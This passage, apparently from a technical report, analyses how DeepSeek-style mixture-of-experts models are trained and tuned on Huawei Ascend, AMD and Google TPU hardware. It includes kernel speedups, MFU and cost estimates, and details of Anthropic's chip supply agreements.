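The team fitted the formulas for these times to measurements on real chips. Better tile sizes alone cut the running time of ordinary matrix multiplication by 6.55%. The solver also identifies the activity that limits speed, so the language model doesn't waste attempts on the others.

The language model then edits the code. After each edit, other software compiles the kernel, runs it on an Ascend chip, checks the results against a test that the model can't change, and measures the speed. AuraKernel keeps a new version only if it is at least 2% faster, since smaller differences could be measurement noise. It arranges its attempts as a tree, so it can go back to an earlier version when a series of edits stops producing gains. It also isn't allowed to move calculations outside the timed part of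 the program, which would make a kernel look faster without saving any time.

In the last stage, AuraKernel records which change helped with which kind of bottleneck and uses these notes on later kernels. The team found that fixed collections of expert advice, which often guide such agents on Nvidia chips, could hold the agent back on the Ascend. Language models' training data also contains far more CUDA than AscendC code, so Nvidia's software lead extends to kernels that AI writes.

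The results varied widely:

| Kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward pass | 1.21 to 1.24 |
| Sparse attention, forward pass | 1.09 to 1.23 |
| Attention indexer, backward pass | 1.16 to 1.21 |
| Normalisation, forward pass | 11.90 |
| Normalisation, backward pass | 3.42 |
| Average of 14 Triton kernels, including the normalisation | 2.06 |

The gain in sparse attention came from exploiting the overlap between neighbouring tokens, which almost always select the same blocks of earlier text. The team measured an overlap of about 99.8%, yet the old kernel fetched the blocks again for every token. The new kernel processes several neighbouring tokens together, reads the earlier text in one continuous stretch and masks out whatever each token did not select. It also stores the largest intermediate results in 16 bits.

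Even so, a speedup of about 1.2 times on the most time-consuming kernel is modest. The 11.90-times speedup was on a kernel whose original version processed data one piece at a time, leaving the vector units mostly idle. AuraKernel was thus best at repairing poor code, but the Ascend remained slow where the problem was scattered memory access.

### How much came from the kernels?

*SLAI T-Rex* divides the tuning into better parallelism, better cooperation between the NPU and the CPU, and better kernels. The kernel measurements make it possible to estimate roughly how the gain splits between the kernels and everything else. The fused kernels saved 6.7 seconds of compute time per step. AuraKernel's work on the backward passes of sparse attention and the indexer saved about another 1.4 seconds. In the team's detailed profile of the kernels, compute time came to 39.8 seconds, so

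39.8 ÷ (39.8 − 6.7 − 1.4) ≈ 1.26

Even if the chips spent all their time calculating, these changes would make training only about 1.26 times as fast. Training became 2.93 times as fast overall, so other changes account for a factor of about 2.3. The estimate leaves out some smaller kernels that AuraKernel also improved, but most of the gain probably came from dividing the model better, which avoided some communication, waiting and recalculation.

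A developer repeating this port can copy the parallel settings from the paper in an afternoon, although the best settings depend on the model and the cluster. Kernels take much longer to write, but anyone can use them once they exist, and the team intends to release its own kernels.

### What an untuned port costs

At a fixed price per chip-hour, the cost of a job is inversely proportional to MFU. As an example, take a job that trains V4-Pro on 100 billion tokens. With 49 billion active parameters, the usual estimate of the work is

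6 × 49 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations

The table assumes that each device rents for $1 an hour and has a peak of 353 trillion operations per second, the figure *HyperParallel-FSDP* uses for its Ascend runs. Neither is a published figure for the Shenzhen cluster, but neither affects the ratio between the two columns.

| | Published recipe | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MFU | 11.67% | 34.22% |
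| Useful operations per second per device | 41 trillion | 121 trillion |
| Device-hours | 198,000 | 68,000 |
| Cost | $198,000 | $68,000 |
| Time on 1,000 devices | 8.3 days | 2.8 days |

A developer who used the published recipe unchanged would pay nearly three times as much for the same result, so training on an Ascend chip can be expensive even when the hourly rent is low. To make up the difference, the rent would have to fall from $1 to 34 cents an hour.

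Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on the size of the job. The paper lists 24 core contributors, although some of them worked on the training data and not on the port. If the tuning cost $2 million in salaries and test time, and saved about $130,000 for every 100 billion tokens, it would pay for itself after about 1.5 trillion tokens. Most post-training jobs are far smaller than that, so a company that only wants to adapt V4 to its own field might reasonably accept the slow version. Pre-training on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, would cost $65 million at the lower of the two MFU figures and $22 million at the higher. Any developer working at that scale would spend a few million dollars on engineering if it could achieve that saving.

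### Slow chips or new code?

The team did not run the same job on Nvidia chips, so its results don't show how much of the low starting point was due to Huawei's platform. Some of it was probably due to V4 itself, since the hyper-connections and sparse attention were new, and a chain of small PyTorch operations is slow on any accelerator. DeepSeek had the same problem and, according to *DeepSeek V4 Infra*, wrote its kernels in TileLang partly to avoid maintaining hundreds of small PyTorch operators. It also had to cut the time that Python code on the CPU took to prepare each kernel. A developer who started from plain PyTorch code on H800s would probably begin with a low MFU too, so part of the factor of 2.93 is probably due to the new model design.

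Other parts of the problem are specific to the Ascend. Each device's small memory forced the four-way split that made communication so time-consuming, and the portable Triton kernels were two to seven times slower than the hardware allowed. On Nvidia chips, a newcomer would have avoided some of the work by using DeepSeek's published kernels.

Pre-training on the Ascend would also be a much harder test than this fine-tuning. The longest fine-tuning run that the team presents as evidence of stability used V4-Flash, the smaller model, on 128 devices. It finished all 800 steps without a numerical failure. Each step used 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the run covered at most 839 million tokens, about 0.003% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train Flash. A fault that occurs once a week on a large cluster might never appear in a run of that size, and faults of this kind reportedly stopped R2.

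## ZAYA1 and other mixture-of-experts training on AMD chips

Moving from Nvidia to AMD should take much less work than moving to Huawei's Ascend. Nvidia and AMD both make GPUs, and AMD's kernel language, HIP, closely mirrors CUDA. A CUDA kernel has to be rewritten for the Ascend, but AMD supplies tools that translate most CUDA code into HIP. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses two of them. One translates the code during compilation, and the other rewrites the source files beforehand by fixed rules. Where translation fails, AI agents compile the code, read the error messages and try fixes until it builds. The agents can also write substitutes for CUDA libraries that have no AMD counterpart.

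Translated code may still run slowly. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can leave half of an AMD group idle. AMD's chips also have different caches and links.

### ZAYA1

The US company Zyphra trained ZAYA1 entirely on AMD chips, with help from AMD and IBM, and released a first version in November 2025. The model has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 760 million are active. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 16 experts, and the router picks one per token. According to Zyphra's *ZAYA1*, the cluster had 1,024 MI300X chips in 128 servers of eight. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and its own AMD network card. The card carries 50 gigabytes per second, as much as each H800's InfiniBand connection in DeepSeek's cluster.

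Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, describe the training. It began with 8 trillion tokens of mostly web text and continued with 4 trillion that included more code and mathematics. About 2 trillion more taught the model to reason and to handle longer texts. By the usual estimate, the work was

6 × 0.76 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 6.4 × 10²² operations

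or about a fiftieth of V3's. The sizes of the layers suggest that the 760 million active parameters leave out the output layer, which is large because ZAYA1's vocabulary has 262,272 entries. With that layer included, the work comes to about a thirtieth of V3's.

Zyphra compared the model with larger dense ones:

| Model | MMLU | Hard problems from MATH | MBPP+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-base | 67.0 | 54.2 | 75.4 |
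| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 68.3 | 47.1 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 63.3 | 6.5 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 71.4 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

These scores are good for so few active parameters, although the large share of mathematics in the training text probably explains much of the lead on MATH. The finished model followed in May 2026. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* that it matched or beat a later version of DeepSeek's R1 on several mathematics and programming tests. They write in their summary that all the training up to supervised fine-tuning was done on the AMD cluster, but they don't say this of the reinforcement learning that came afterwards.

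The scores are evidence that the AMD cluster calculated correctly over a long run, but they don't measure its speed. Zyphra's announcement gives the cluster "over 750 PFLOPs of real-world training performance", or about 732 trillion operations per second per chip. Zyphra measured this on a stack of simple dense layers in BF16, without attention or a router, according to a footnote in a press release from AMD (2025). The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the speed each H800 achieved in V3's full training, although it is nearly twice as high.

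ZAYA1's own training must have been much slower. At 750 quadrillion operations per second, the entire run would have taken between one and two days. But Anthony and colleagues report that a faulty chip disrupted training about once a week until they found it, so the run evidently lasted weeks. Unless the run used only a small part of the cluster, most of that peak performance went unused.

### Links between pairs of chips

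The biggest difference from an Nvidia server was in the links. In an Nvidia server, all eight chips connect to a switch, so a chip can use its full bandwidth even when it exchanges data with only one other chip. An MI300X instead has a separate link of 64 gigabytes per second to each of the other seven chips. If n chips take part in an exchange, each can use only n − 1 of its links:

bandwidth per chip = (n − 1) × 64 gigabytes per second

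| Chips taking part | MI300X, gigabytes per second per chip | Share of the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 14% |
| 4 | 192 | 43% |
| 8 | 448 | 100% |

Sending one gigabyte between two chips therefore takes about 16 milliseconds, compared with 2.2 milliseconds at the full rate. Code from Nvidia clusters is often written for chips connected through a switch and splits work over two or four of them, which is a poor choice on this hardware. For example, the Shenzhen team's two-way split of V4's attention would use only one of each chip's seven links.

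Zyphra normally split work across all eight chips in a server or did not split it at all, but when it trained on texts of 32,768 tokens, it divided each text between two chips. The chips exchanged keys and values over a single link while they continued calculating. This worked because ZAYA1's attention compresses keys and values to an eighth of their usual size. Zyphra reports that training on these long texts was about as efficient as training on texts of 4,096 tokens.

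### Matrix shapes, libraries and faults

Before fixing the model's dimensions, Zyphra measured how fast the MI300X multiplied matrices of many shapes. It found that a multiplication needs about 200 billion operations to reach full speed, which is roughly the product of two square matrices with 4,600 rows each. Experts are far smaller than that. With 256 tokens, the number Zyphra tuned for, an expert's first multiplication takes

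2 × 256 × 2,048 × 4,096 ≈ 4.3 billion operations

or about 2% of the 200 billion. Nvidia's engineers found the same weakness in V3 on H100s, so it comes from the mixture of experts and not from AMD's hardware.

AMD also offers two libraries for matrix multiplication, rocBLAS and hipBLASLt, each with many algorithms. Zyphra timed them on the matrix shapes in its model and stored the fastest choice for each in a table, which the training software loaded at startup. The number of tokens per expert changes with every batch, so a complete table would have been enormous. Zyphra covered only 128 to 384 tokens, assuming the router would keep the load fairly even.

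The rest of the software needed less work. Zyphra used a modified version of Megatron and found that a basic version mostly ran on AMD chips without changes. Nvidia's kernel for normalising data was slow after translation to HIP, so the engineers wrote their own.

They also wrote kernels for the optimiser, Muon, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so their kernel calculates one half and copies it to the other. This saves nearly half the arithmetic and would help on any chip.

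Reliability took more effort. Network cards sometimes reset their links, which stalled the whole run for one to three minutes, so Zyphra increased the software's timeout. The faulty chip that disturbed training every week was harder to find because it corrupted numbers without reporting an error, and the only sign was a sudden jump in the loss. Each time the loss jumped, Zyphra's monitoring software restarted the run from an earlier saved state.

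### The traffic that ZAYA1 avoided

ZAYA1 doesn't test the part of DeepSeek's method that depends most on the hardware, which is overlapping all-to-all traffic with computation. In the initial pre-training, every chip held the whole model with all 16 experts, and only the optimiser's data was divided among the chips. Tokens never had to leave a chip to reach their expert, so there was no all-to-all traffic. The chips still had to combine their gradients, but that exchange happens once per step instead of in every layer, and most of it can overlap with the backward pass.

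This was possible because the model is small and the chip's memory is large. ZAYA1's parameters take up about 17 gigabytes in BF16. V3's take up 1,342 gigabytes, enough to fill seven MI300Xs before counting gradients or intermediate results. A developer training V3 on this cluster would have to spread the experts over many chips and then need AMD counterparts of DeepSeek's communication kernels and DualPipe. Washbourne and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models and other ways of dividing the work remain to be tested.

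### X-MoE: DeepSeek-style models on a supercomputer

In *X-MoE*, Yuan, Dash and colleagues (2025) addressed the all-to-all problem directly. They tested models with DeepSeek's design on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its AMD MI250X chips are older than the MI300X and consist of two dies, each of which software treats as a separate GPU. The eight dies in a server share four network cards that each carry 25 gigabytes per second, which leaves 12.5 gigabytes per second per die, a quarter of what each H800 had in DeepSeek's cluster.

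Existing MoE software did badly on this machine. Two well-known frameworks, DeepSpeed-MoE and Tutel, reached less than 10 trillion operations per second on each die, about 5% of its peak of 191.5 trillion. They relied on kernels for Nvidia chips or on slow general-purpose replacements. They also dated from a time when MoE models had a few large experts instead of V3's many small ones. X-MoE changes three things:

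- Older software gives every expert a buffer of fixed size and fills the empty places with zeros, which then travel over the network too. X-MoE stores only real tokens, with lists that record where each belongs. In the 201-billion-parameter model, this halved the time for the all-to-all and cut the memory for one layer's intermediate results from 2.81 to 1.21 gigabytes.
- Like DeepSeek's software, X-MoE sends only one copy of a token to each server that needs it.
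- Tensor parallelism normally leaves a full copy of the same tokens on several chips. X-MoE makes each chip keep only its own section of the text while the tokens pass through the experts.

A simple calculation explains the gain from sending single copies. In a test on four servers, a token's eight experts would be in 3.6 different servers on average if the router chose at random. Of the eight copies, a share of

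1 − 3.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 55%

is therefore unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues measured 54.8%. Removing these copies cut the time for traffic between servers by 52.5% and made the sending of tokens 1.55 times as fast.

The combined effect was largest on models that the older software could not fit into memory:

| Model | Dies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55 billion parameters | 256 | 1.42 times as fast as Tutel, 5.15 times as fast as DeepSpeed-TED |
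| 201 billion | 256 | Ran; the other frameworks ran out of memory |
| 545 billion, 28.7 billion active | 1,024 | Ran at 10.44 quadrillion operations per second in total; the others ran out of memory |

The largest model is close to V3 in size and design, so V3's design can run on AMD hardware. But the speed was very low. Each die did about 10.2 trillion operations per second, or 5.3% of its peak, compared with 38.9% on DeepSeek's H800s. At that rate, the 1,024 dies would need

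3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10.44 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 316 million seconds

or ten years to pre-train V3.

Much of the problem is the network. In runs on more than 256 dies, some all-to-all exchanges took over ten times as long as the average, probably because tokens had to cross between racks and other users' jobs were on the same network. On 1,024 dies, X-MoE also no longer outperformed Tutel on the 55-billion-parameter model. X-MoE reduces the traffic, but unlike DualPipe, its three methods do not overlap the remaining communication with computation. Frontier is also a shared scientific machine whose links are slow for this kind of training, so a dedicated AMD cluster should do considerably better.

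A smaller test on eight Nvidia A100s suggests that Tutel's weakness on Frontier was partly due to software. X-MoE was slightly slower than Tutel on a shortened 10-billion-parameter model, at 62.5 against 64.0 trillion operations per second. The two tests used different models and clusters, so the comparison is rough, but Yuan and colleagues also found that Tutel's kernel wastes memory on AMD chips by storing one of the largest buffers in 32 bits.

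The experiments measured speed and memory and did not produce a finished large model. Yuan and colleagues checked that training worked properly by comparing the loss with DeepSpeed-MoE's, using the smallest model on 16 GPUs.

### DeepSeek-V4-Flash on older AMD chips

Older chips also lack newer number formats. V4-Flash stores its experts' parameters in FP4, a four-bit number format, and the MI250, a close relative of Frontier's chip, has no FP4 arithmetic. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, Huang (2026) still ran the model on four of these chips, but only for inference.

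In one version, the software converts the numbers while the model runs. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Doubling these values makes them all whole numbers, so the chip can multiply them with its 8-bit integer units and correct the scale afterwards. The parameters stay at four bits in memory, but unpacking them takes time at every step.

Correct results were harder to get than speed. An early version produced about 60 tokens per second, but its answers were wrong because one kernel returned only zeros and another read blocks of parameters in the wrong order. With both problems fixed, the speed fell to about 15 tokens per second, and further tuning raised it to 74.5 on two chips. On all four chips, the model now generates about 89 tokens per second for one user and 1,327 in total for 64 users.

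### Larger AMD runs in 2026

Zyphra has since trained a bigger model on the MI300X. *ZAYA1-74B-Preview* describes a model with 74 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, trained on about 18 trillion tokens of text. By the usual estimate, training took 4.3 × 10²³ operations, about an eighth of V3's pre-training. The cluster has also grown to 1,536 chips, according to AMD.

At this size, Zyphra could no longer fit the parameters and gradients on one chip. The BF16 parameters alone take up 148 of its 192 gigabytes, and the gradients need at least as much again. The announcement mentions "expert-context-parallel folding", which presumably means that each group of chips splits up the text for attention and the experts for the MoE layers. If each group is a single server, tokens still never cross the slower network to reach an expert. The announcement doesn't give the group size or the training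 speed.

AMD's researchers trained Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, on the company's own chips. They changed the connections between layers so that communication could overlap with computation, much as Meituan did in LongCat. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a 12.7% gain in training speed over an ordinary design with expert parallelism. That is less than the 20% to 70% gain estimated for overlap in V3, but Instella-MoE is a much smaller model.

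There is less evidence for models of DeepSeek's size. In a white paper, AMD (2025) reported a speed test of a 2-trillion-parameter model on 768 MI300Xs, with the experts spread over several chips, and extrapolated the results to larger clusters. AMD has also published a guide to pre-training V4-Flash on its newer MI355X. Its engineers had to adapt Megatron to V4's mixed attention types and hyper-connections.

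Meta has by far the largest AMD training operation in these sources, but mostly for recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on. It trains them on tens of thousands of MI350X chips. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and AMD, report that the MI350X averaged 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200 on a selection of these models. Tuning made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port. Part of the gain came from the MI350X's larger memory, 288 gigabytes against the B200's 180, which allowed bigger batches and less recalculation.

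The comparison gives AMD a power advantage, because Meta limits its air-cooled B200 to 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, while the MI350X gets 1,000. Even so, the AMD chip was weaker at matrix multiplication, partly because Nvidia's library handles irregular shapes better.

Recommendation models also need all-to-all exchanges, so Meta's result is more relevant to V3 than ZAYA1's is. But the MI350X keeps the direct links between pairs of chips. Its total bandwidth within a server is 538 gigabytes per second, or about 77 per link, compared with 900 through Nvidia's switch. Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but Zhang and colleagues leave those results for a later paper.

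## Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium: leading models trained without CUDA

AMD's chips and software closely resemble Nvidia's, but Google's TPU works on different principles, and tools that translate CUDA for AMD don't work on it. Google still trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic trains Claude on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on Nvidia GPUs. These models are the best evidence that a developer can do without CUDA, though few developers have the resources of these two companies.

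### How a TPU works

A TPU multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of simple cells. Each cell holds one entry of the first matrix while entries of the second move across the grid. The cell multiplies each arriving entry by the one it holds, adds the product to a running sum from its neighbour and passes the sum on. Finished sums come out at the edge, so the intermediate ones never have to go to memory.

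The grid in Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, is 256 by 256, according to Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues in *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*. All 65,536 cells can work at once, but only on large matrices, because the grid takes time to fill and drain, and a matrix narrower than 256 leaves some cells idle.

The compiler, XLA, processes a whole program before it runs, merging operations and scheduling transfers between chips to overlap with calculation. PyTorch on a GPU normally starts one kernel after another. XLA works best when the size of every matrix is known beforehand. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that a change in batch size or text length can force XLA to compile the program again.

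The network is a three-dimensional torus, in which each chip links directly to its nearest neighbours and the links at the edges wrap round to the opposite side. One system can contain 9,216 Ironwood chips, whereas the fast links in an H800 server connect eight. A torus suits exchanges in which every chip passes data to its neighbour, but is worse at sending data to arbitrary chips, because the data has to pass through others on the way. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives the layout of 256 chips as 4 × 8 × 8. In that layout, two randomly chosen chips are five links apart on average, with one link in the first dimension and two in each of the others.

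Amazon's Trainium also uses systolic arrays and has its own compiler, called Neuron.

### Which of DeepSeek's methods fit

V3's model design suits the TPU quite well. Its width of 7,168 and its experts' inner width of 2,048 are both multiples of 256, so the experts' matrices divide evenly over the TPU's array. The compressed vector in latent attention has 576 numbers, which isn't a multiple of 256, so the software may have to pad it with zeros.

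Routing is harder, because the number of tokens that go to each expert changes with every batch. Google's Megablox kernel handles this without padding, as X-MoE does on AMD chips. Megablox takes all the tokens in one long matrix, sorted by expert, and processes them in groups of unequal length.

The TPU also has a separate processor for moving tokens, a feature DeepSeek asked chipmakers for. Ironwood's SparseCores, which Google designed for irregular memory access, can run exchanges between chips while the matrix units continue calculating. In Google's tests on a mixture-of-experts model with 110 billion parameters, this overlap cut the time per step by 15%.

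DeepSeek's FP8 method fits badly. DeepSeek gave every 128 numbers their own scale, which means cutting each sum into pieces of 128, and a piece that short fills only half of Ironwood's array. A developer who tried it described the result in the discussion below Liang and Mehta, in *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood*. For one expert's matrix product, the compiler's estimates were:

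| Method | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| BF16, one product | 20,128 |
| FP8, one product | 12,951 |
| FP8, 16 products with pieces of 128 | 160,272 |

On a TPU, DeepSeek's method of scaling numbers in small groups would make FP8 eight times slower than BF16, because the chip's matrix array would spend 92% of the time filling and draining. Liang, a Google engineer, confirmed the analysis and recommended groups of at least 512. Google's next training chip, TPU 8t, will apply scales to small groups in hardware, as Nvidia's Blackwell already does.

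The communication kernels don't carry over to other chips, since DeepSeek wrote them for NVLink and InfiniBand. They still speed up training on newer Nvidia chips. According to daily.dev's summary of a test by PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius on 256 B200s, the kernels made training of the 671-billion-parameter model 32% faster than standard all-to-all software did. Google's engineers tried expert parallelism on their 110-billion-parameter model, but all-to-all communication became a bottleneck that they could not remove.

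### DeepSeek-V3 on 256 TPUs

Google trained V3's design without the all-to-all by using fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each chip permanently stores only a slice of the parameters. Just before a layer runs, the chips send one another their slices so that each briefly holds the whole layer, and tokens don't have to move between chips to reach their experts. This traffic follows the same pattern at every step, so XLA can plan it. Google also didn't use pipeline stages, so it didn't need a schedule like DualPipe. The 256 chips have 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 49 terabytes in total, and Google moved some intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory.

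Liang and Mehta report 2,590 tokens per second per chip in BF16 and 3,307 in FP8, a gain of 28%. They don't report MFU, but it can be estimated. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy's *Ironwood* (2025) puts the FP8 peak of 9,216 chips at 42.5 exaflops, or about 4,610 trillion operations per second per chip. The BF16 peak is half that. The table assumes 250 billion operations per token, as in V3's own training.

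| Run | Useful operations per second per chip | MFU against the BF16 peak | MFU against the FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 Ironwood chips, BF16 | 648 trillion | 28% | – |
| 256 Ironwood chips, FP8 | 827 trillion | 36% | 18% |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, mostly FP8 | 385 trillion | 39% | 19.5% |

By this estimate, the TPUs came close to DeepSeek's utilisation, and each chip did more than twice as much useful work as an H800. Pre-training V3 at this speed would take 1.24 million chip-hours instead of 2.66 million, so it would cost no more than DeepSeek's run if a TPU rented for $4.29 an hour or less.

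The actual cost could be much lower. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour to own and run, and its comparisons imply about $1.21 for an outside company that buys the chips. At those rates, V3's pre-training would cost Google $1.3 million and the outside company $1.5 million. These figures leave out a cloud provider's profit, and Ironwood is a newer chip than the H800. Ironwood does less well against the GB200, a chip from the same period, which processed 4,020 tokens per second with the same model design in the tests by Nvidia's engineers.

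So DeepSeek's low cost seems to carry over to TPUs, even though much of its code does not. The main doubt is whether the result would hold in a larger cluster. In FSDP, every chip receives all 257 experts of a layer, about 11 gigabytes in FP8, but each token uses only nine of them. In BF16, a parameter takes two bytes to send and does two operations for each token that uses it, so

operations per byte received = tokens per chip × 9 ÷ 257

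Jajoo and colleagues calculate that an Ironwood chip can do about 11,500 operations in the time it takes to send one byte along one dimension of the torus. If the traffic uses all three dimensions, a chip needs about 110,000 tokens at a time to run at full speed. DeepSeek's training steps covered about 63 million tokens. That is enough for 256 chips, which would get 245,000 each, but 2,048 chips would get only 31,000 each, and the links would limit the MFU to about 28% even with perfect overlap. A bigger cluster would need larger steps, or the expert parallelism that Google had trouble with. One user in the discussion had already noticed that splitting a step into many small batches causes excessive traffic, because the chips have to send the experts again for each batch.

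Google's test also covers much less than a complete training run. The FP8 loss stayed close to the BF16 loss over what Liang describes as a limited number of steps. The developer who tested the groups of 128 later saw sudden jumps in the loss with Google's recommended fixed scales. The jumps disappeared, at least for 12,000 steps, when the software calculated the scales during training.

Most published MFU figures for other models on TPUs are for dense models or older mixtures of experts. Google's open-source training software, MaxText, supports V3, but the results listed in its *Optimized models tiering* include none for a DeepSeek model. The table also includes a result from Wizwand's *LLM Training on Qwen-3 30B-A3B (tpu-v5p-1024)* for a newer Qwen model.

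| Model | Type | TPU system | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Dense | 512 v5p chips | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dense | 256 Trillium chips | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 256 Trillium chips | 38.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Eight large experts | 256 v5p chips | 52.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Eight large experts | 256 Trillium chips | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Many small experts | v5p-1024 | 31.3% |

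Mixtures of experts lose some efficiency on TPUs, as they do on GPUs. Trillium, the generation after v5p, enlarged the array from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256. That may be one reason Mixtral's MFU is lower on Trillium, but the two chips' memory and links also differ. Google also changed how it counts attention at some point, so some older figures may be too high.

### Gemini, Claude and the supply agreements

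Basile and colleagues, who work at Google, write that the company uses TPUs to both train and serve Gemini. They don't list individual versions, but Ibarra and colleagues report that every generation of Gemini has run on TPUs.

Anthropic (2026) is similarly general about Claude. It says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, choosing the best chip for each job, but doesn't say which version it trained on which chip. In a second announcement that month, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and that Amazon was its primary provider for training. Neither announcement gives training speeds, so Claude is evidence that Trainium works at a very large scale, but not that it is cheap.

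The supply agreements have grown quickly:

| Date | Supplier | Chips | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | TPUs | About 1 gigawatt |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | Next-generation TPUs, from 2027 | About 3.5 gigawatts |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 gigawatts, over $100 billion in ten years |

The figure for October 2025 comes from the news site algeriatech.news. Ibarra and colleagues put Anthropic's commitment in late 2025 at more than one million TPUs, about 400,000 of them bought and the rest rented, mainly for training. Anthropic and Google described the first agreement of April 2026 only as "multiple gigawatts". Verdict reported the more exact figure from a securities filing by Broadcom, the chip company that supplies the TPUs. Under the Amazon agreement, nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity was due by the end of 2026.

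Anthropic's filing to go public shows that these plans are binding. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the company owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. Google and Amazon, whose own chips Anthropic uses to train Claude, receive 84% of the total. Some of that money may pay for Nvidia chips in their data centres, so the 84% isn't an exact measure of spending on TPUs and Trainium.

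### Was CUDA ever necessary?

Google trained the first Gemini models on its TPUs and released them in December 2023, a year before V3. CUDA was therefore not strictly necessary for training leading models even before DeepSeek published its method. V3 added no evidence on this question, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips with CUDA kernels.

Google, however, has an advantage over a typical buyer because it designs the chip, the compiler and the model. Its engineers can fix a slow operation at whichever level is easiest, or ask for a change in the next chip. A company that rents accelerators by the hour can't do this.

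Anthropic's example partly answers that objection, because the company trains on TPUs and Trainium but makes neither chip. But it has close ties to both suppliers. Amazon had invested $8 billion before the April agreement, and then added $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Broadcom's financing is also unusual. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that accumulates instead of being due in cash.

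Scale matters even more than ownership. If a company spends $100 billion on Trainium, engineers who make its software 1% faster save about $1 billion. For a developer who spends $5.6 million on one training run, the same improvement saves $56,000, less than one engineer's yearly salary. A low training cost therefore makes it harder to justify moving to another chip, unless somebody else has already ported the software. DeepSeek's method lets smaller developers train large models, but those developers have the most reason to choose the chip whose software already works.

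Anthropic's spending also suggests that large buyers don't want to replace Nvidia completely. The company still uses Nvidia GPUs and says that using several kinds of chip makes its service more resilient. A company can learn to work without CUDA mainly to have more suppliers and more bargaining power.

### PyTorch on TPUs

Smaller developers depend on Google to do the porting, and most of them write in PyTorch. Google's own software for TPUs uses JAX, another Python framework. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes the shortcomings of PyTorch/XLA, an earlier way to run PyTorch on TPUs, released in 2020. Developers had to mark in their code which parts to compile, and compiling was very slow. They also couldn't run operations one at a time, which is how most people find errors in PyTorch. Every chip had to run exactly the same program, so even a little extra logging on one of them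 caused trouble.

Google began a replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and published the code on 20 October 2026. In the simplest case, a developer changes `model.to("cuda")` to `model.to("tpu")`. The software can run operations one at a time, merge them into larger pieces as they arrive, or compile the whole program with XLA. Merging alone makes the unmodified code at least 50% faster than running operations one at a time. The team has checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, run on TPUs without changes. These include versions of DeepSeek's models.

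Getting a model to run on a TPU is easier than getting it to run fast. Simpson writes that the one-line change can't give a TPU's best speed, because many developers chose their matrix sizes and ways of dividing the work to suit GPUs. For example, attention heads 64 numbers wide are common in PyTorch models, but it takes 256 to fill Ironwood's array. Developers also still have to write fast TPU kernels in Pallas or a language that compiles to it.

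The first training results are good, but they are for an easy case, the small dense model Qwen3-8B. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that Google reached an MFU of up to 52% and that speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 8,192. The release includes a recipe for Qwen3-235B, a mixture of experts, but the report gives no MFU for it. Qwen3-235B would be a better test of DeepSeek-style training, because Qwen3-8B has no routing and no experts to move.

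In an outside test of inference on a large mixture-of-experts model, Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 397B through TorchTPU and found that Google's Ironwood delivered up to 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200. Ironwood's advantage was greatest when it served many users at once with slow responses. Nvidia's chips were faster over most of the range tested, and the TPU's advantage came from its lower price. At medium response times, Nvidia's larger GB300 system delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar than Ironwood, using a way of splitting up inference that Google had not yet optimised for outside users. Tuning this one model took hundreds of engineering hours, which a mid-sized company could manage, but Google's own specialists did much of the work.

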